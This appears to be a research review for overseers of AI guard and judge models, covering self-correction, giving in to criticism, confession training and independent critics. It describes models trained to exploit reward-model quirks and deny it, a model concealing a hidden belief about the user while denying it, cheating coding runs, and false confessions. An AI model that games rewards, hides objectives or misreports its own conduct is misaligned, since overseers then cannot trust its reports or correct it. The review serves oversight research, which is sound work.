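Zhang measured how often 29 open-weight models corrected wrong answers, and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones, when asked to reconsider. The task most like a guard's was answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. On that task, reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 wrong answers but made 159 right answers wrong. Still, the 281 answers it changed included 35% of its original errors, about four times as many as 281 answers picked at random would include.

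Zhang also tried to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. For one Qwen model on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers predicted to improve raised it to 86.0%. For another model, on questions about cause and effect, the same approach blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

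### From early failures to newer models

Early evidence on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticize their answer and answer again, without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

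Some earlier papers reported gains from review, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so a review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. A guard with two labels would reach 100%, because telling it that "safe" is wrong also tells it the right label.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on hard maths problems, while a far more accurate DeepSeek model corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and so harder to correct. However, the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors in 500 problems and corrected about five, which is too few to establish a difference. Every model did worse when given hints about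 where the error was.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, report better results for newer models, especially on answers that are easy to check. One of their tasks was to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A proposed solution is simple to check even when finding one is hard. The table compares this task with multiple-choice reasoning questions. Its rates for wrong answers made right and right answers made wrong come from the published shares.

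| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers mended | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reasoning | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |

Haiku changed many of its answers to the reasoning questions but did no better overall. Across about 23 smaller tasks in the same reasoning benchmark, reviews helped more where two LLM judges had rated the answers as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). By analogy, a guard might be better at reconsidering whether a message contains a phone number than whether a joke is harassment.

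### Holding to an answer and giving in to criticism

A model asked to reconsider may respond to the request itself instead of the case. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, separated two such effects. A model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, and let it choose again. They had invented this other model, so they could vary its advice freely. In half of the conditions, they also hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx" in the transcript.

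Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. With its answer visible and no advice, it never changed. When the researchers replaced its answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, the model usually changed the wrong answer, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. The effect disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to a different model, which suggests the model kept the answer because it was its own.

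The same model gave far too much weight to criticism. A perfectly rational reader should keep an answer as long as its confidence in that answer exceeds the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence at which Gemma changed a hidden answer half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence above which a rational reader keeps the answer | Confidence at which Gemma changed half the time |
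|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When its own confidence was below 77%, Gemma mostly followed an adviser who was right 50% of the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than a coin toss. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. GPT-4o showed both effects, but these are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

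A system that changes its verdict when asked to reconsider may be complying with the request rather than correcting an error it has found. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator* by giving eight models the same counterargument in two ways. In one, a user presented it as a reply to the model's answer. In the other, the model compared its original answer with the counterargument side by side, as an LLM judge would. GPT-4.1 abandoned a right answer 23.5% of the time when the user objected and 13.4% of the time in the side-by-side comparison. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80.3% and 43.4%. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that changed its answer less often when the user objected.

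The most effective objection contained no argument. When the user wrote only "The answer should be" and named another option, the models switched in 92.9% of the cases where they had been wrong and 75.7% of those where they had been right. Suppose an overseer objected this way to all 100 of the guard's labels, and the same rates held. The guard would correct about 19 of its 20 errors but change about 61 of its 80 right labels to wrong ones, leaving its accuracy at 38%. Only 23% of the changed labels would have been wrong originally, barely more than the 20% of all labels that were wrong. Kim and Khashabi used questions on which models had disagreed, so a real guard might keep its label more often on clear cases.

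Other models have changed their verdicts just as readily, such as the judges that switched when a user argued for the other answer, and Mistral-7B, which revised most of its verdicts after a correction to labels it had apparently ignored. An overseer can reduce this effect by not hinting at the answer she expects. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to review their yes-or-no answers. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral wording lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

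Asking the judge how sure it is doesn't avoid the problem. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models to rate their confidence, then let them either give their answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.51 to 0.68), but it usually predicted much better whether the model would give its answer. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did (AUC of 0.62 to 0.80).

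### Confessions

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to report their own misconduct. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the model first answers and then writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, not on the quality of the answer. The paper describes the share of misbehaviour that these confessions missed as low.

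Separating the rewards matters because a combined reward can teach a model not to report its shortcuts. Suppose the bridge judge picks summary A for being shorter, without reading the article. The verdict is right and earns one point. If admitting the shortcut reduces the reward by half a point, the judge gets 1 point for not mentioning it and 0.5 for admitting it, so training favours leaving it out. With separate rewards, the verdict earns its point either way, and the report earns one point for admitting the shortcut and none for denying it.

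This works only if the developer can recognize an honest report during training. If nobody can tell that the judge skipped the article, a false denial may receive the highest score. A developer could also undo the separation later by using confessions to penalize the behaviour they reveal, which would again reward silence.

Self-reports may also change under training that doesn't target them. *hacktrace* (2026) compares a readout of a coding model's activations in cheating and honest runs, before and after further training. The difference between cheating and honest runs kept almost the same direction when measured over the code (a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means no change), but the similarity was only 0.61 at the point where the model reports on itself. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes failure disclosure as "unstable under reinforcement learning"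 in its subtitle.

Training a model to admit one kind of fault sometimes makes it more likely to admit others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to make factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The model then tended to admit to hidden objectives too, even when instructed to conceal them. Anthropic found weaker transfer when it trained open-weight models to answer "did you lie?" about their own statements. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie covered in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds.

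Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted quirk confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, mostly about maximizing engagement and collecting data. The question largely determined the details. An overseer who asks a guard whether it favours paying customers may therefore get a detailed but invented admission. She could test for this by also asking about something the guard can't have done, such as misusing a database it has no access to.

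A model's denial also proves little if training has taught it to deny. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 versions of two Qwen models with hidden behaviours. One believed the user was female and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but when asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender. Its working text stated both the belief and the plan to deny it. Methods for detecting lies from activations or token probabilities did little or no better than chance on some of these models, with median accuracies between 50% and 65%. A judge that read the working text reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose working text revealed the belief.

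### A critic that didn't give the verdict

An overseer could instead have a separate critic review the answer. Dietz and colleagues compared three reviewers of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. For example, the model added countries' populations in brackets because it had learned that the reward model scored such answers higher. The reviewers were the model itself, a copy of Llama without this training, and an "honest persona". The persona is an adapter that is switched on only to write the review, after the model has answered, so it can't affect the answer. The last two columns show what the published rates would give for 1,000 answers, of which 50 are bad.

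| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Good answers cleared | Caught out of 50 | False alarms out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary Llama | 46.1% | 98.3% | 23 | 16 |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 48 | 45 |

The ordinary Llama had never learned about the invented quirks, so it could only notice that some answers looked odd. The persona often named the quirk responsible, but this doesn't prove that it remembered how each answer came about. The list of quirks is in the model's weights, so the persona might recognize them in anyone's writing. Dietz and colleagues could test this by having it review similar text written by a person. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried two to four wordings of the request for each reviewer and reported the best result.

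A critic that shares no hidden knowledge with the system has to rely on seeing the case differently. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a model reviewing its work in the same conversation tends to approve it, because everything that led to the work is still in its context. It proposes starting a new session and showing the model only the finished product. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a new session improved F1 by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. In 900 review sessions, a single review by a different top model scored highest, though not significantly higher than a new session with the same model. Smaller critics offered no advantage.

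Even strong reviewers can fail when they lack the necessary information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, review pairs of programs written for the same request, one right and one wrong. The seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. The best reviewer judged both programs correctly in only 19% of pairs. Switching from a lenient reviewer to a strict one would mostly replace missed errors with false alarms.

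Using a critic should also work better than asking the same system several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues had copies of a GPT-3.5 model debate maths problems and reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### What an overseer can act on

The most useful request for finding wrong verdicts is a second verdict from a system that hasn't been shown the first. The overseer can run the guard again in a new session, or use a different model, and send the cases where the verdicts differ to a person. She only has to assume that these cases contain more errors than a random sample, not that the second verdict is better. Running the same guard at temperature zero with the same prompt would repeat the first verdict, so she has to change something, such as the order of the answers or the model.

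Error reports are more useful for finding faults in how a system works. If the bridge judge reports that it never opened the article, the overseer can check the log and then look for the same omission in thousands of other verdicts. A vague admission that the judge "may have overlooked some details" gives her nothing to check. Even a good report doesn't mean the judge will stop making the mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares six frontier models' explanations of an error with their accuracy in separate sessions, and finds that the two can diverge.

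An explanation is the least direct way to find an error, because a system can defend a wrong verdict without mentioning any doubt. It is more useful after something else has flagged the case, when the reviewer can use a quoted sentence or a named rule to decide where to look.

Before relying on any of these requests, an overseer could try them on a few hundred verdicts that people have already checked. She would count how many wrong verdicts the system corrects when asked to reconsider, and how many right ones it changes to wrong ones. When asking it to report its errors, she would count the real errors it reports, the ones it leaves out and the ones it invents.
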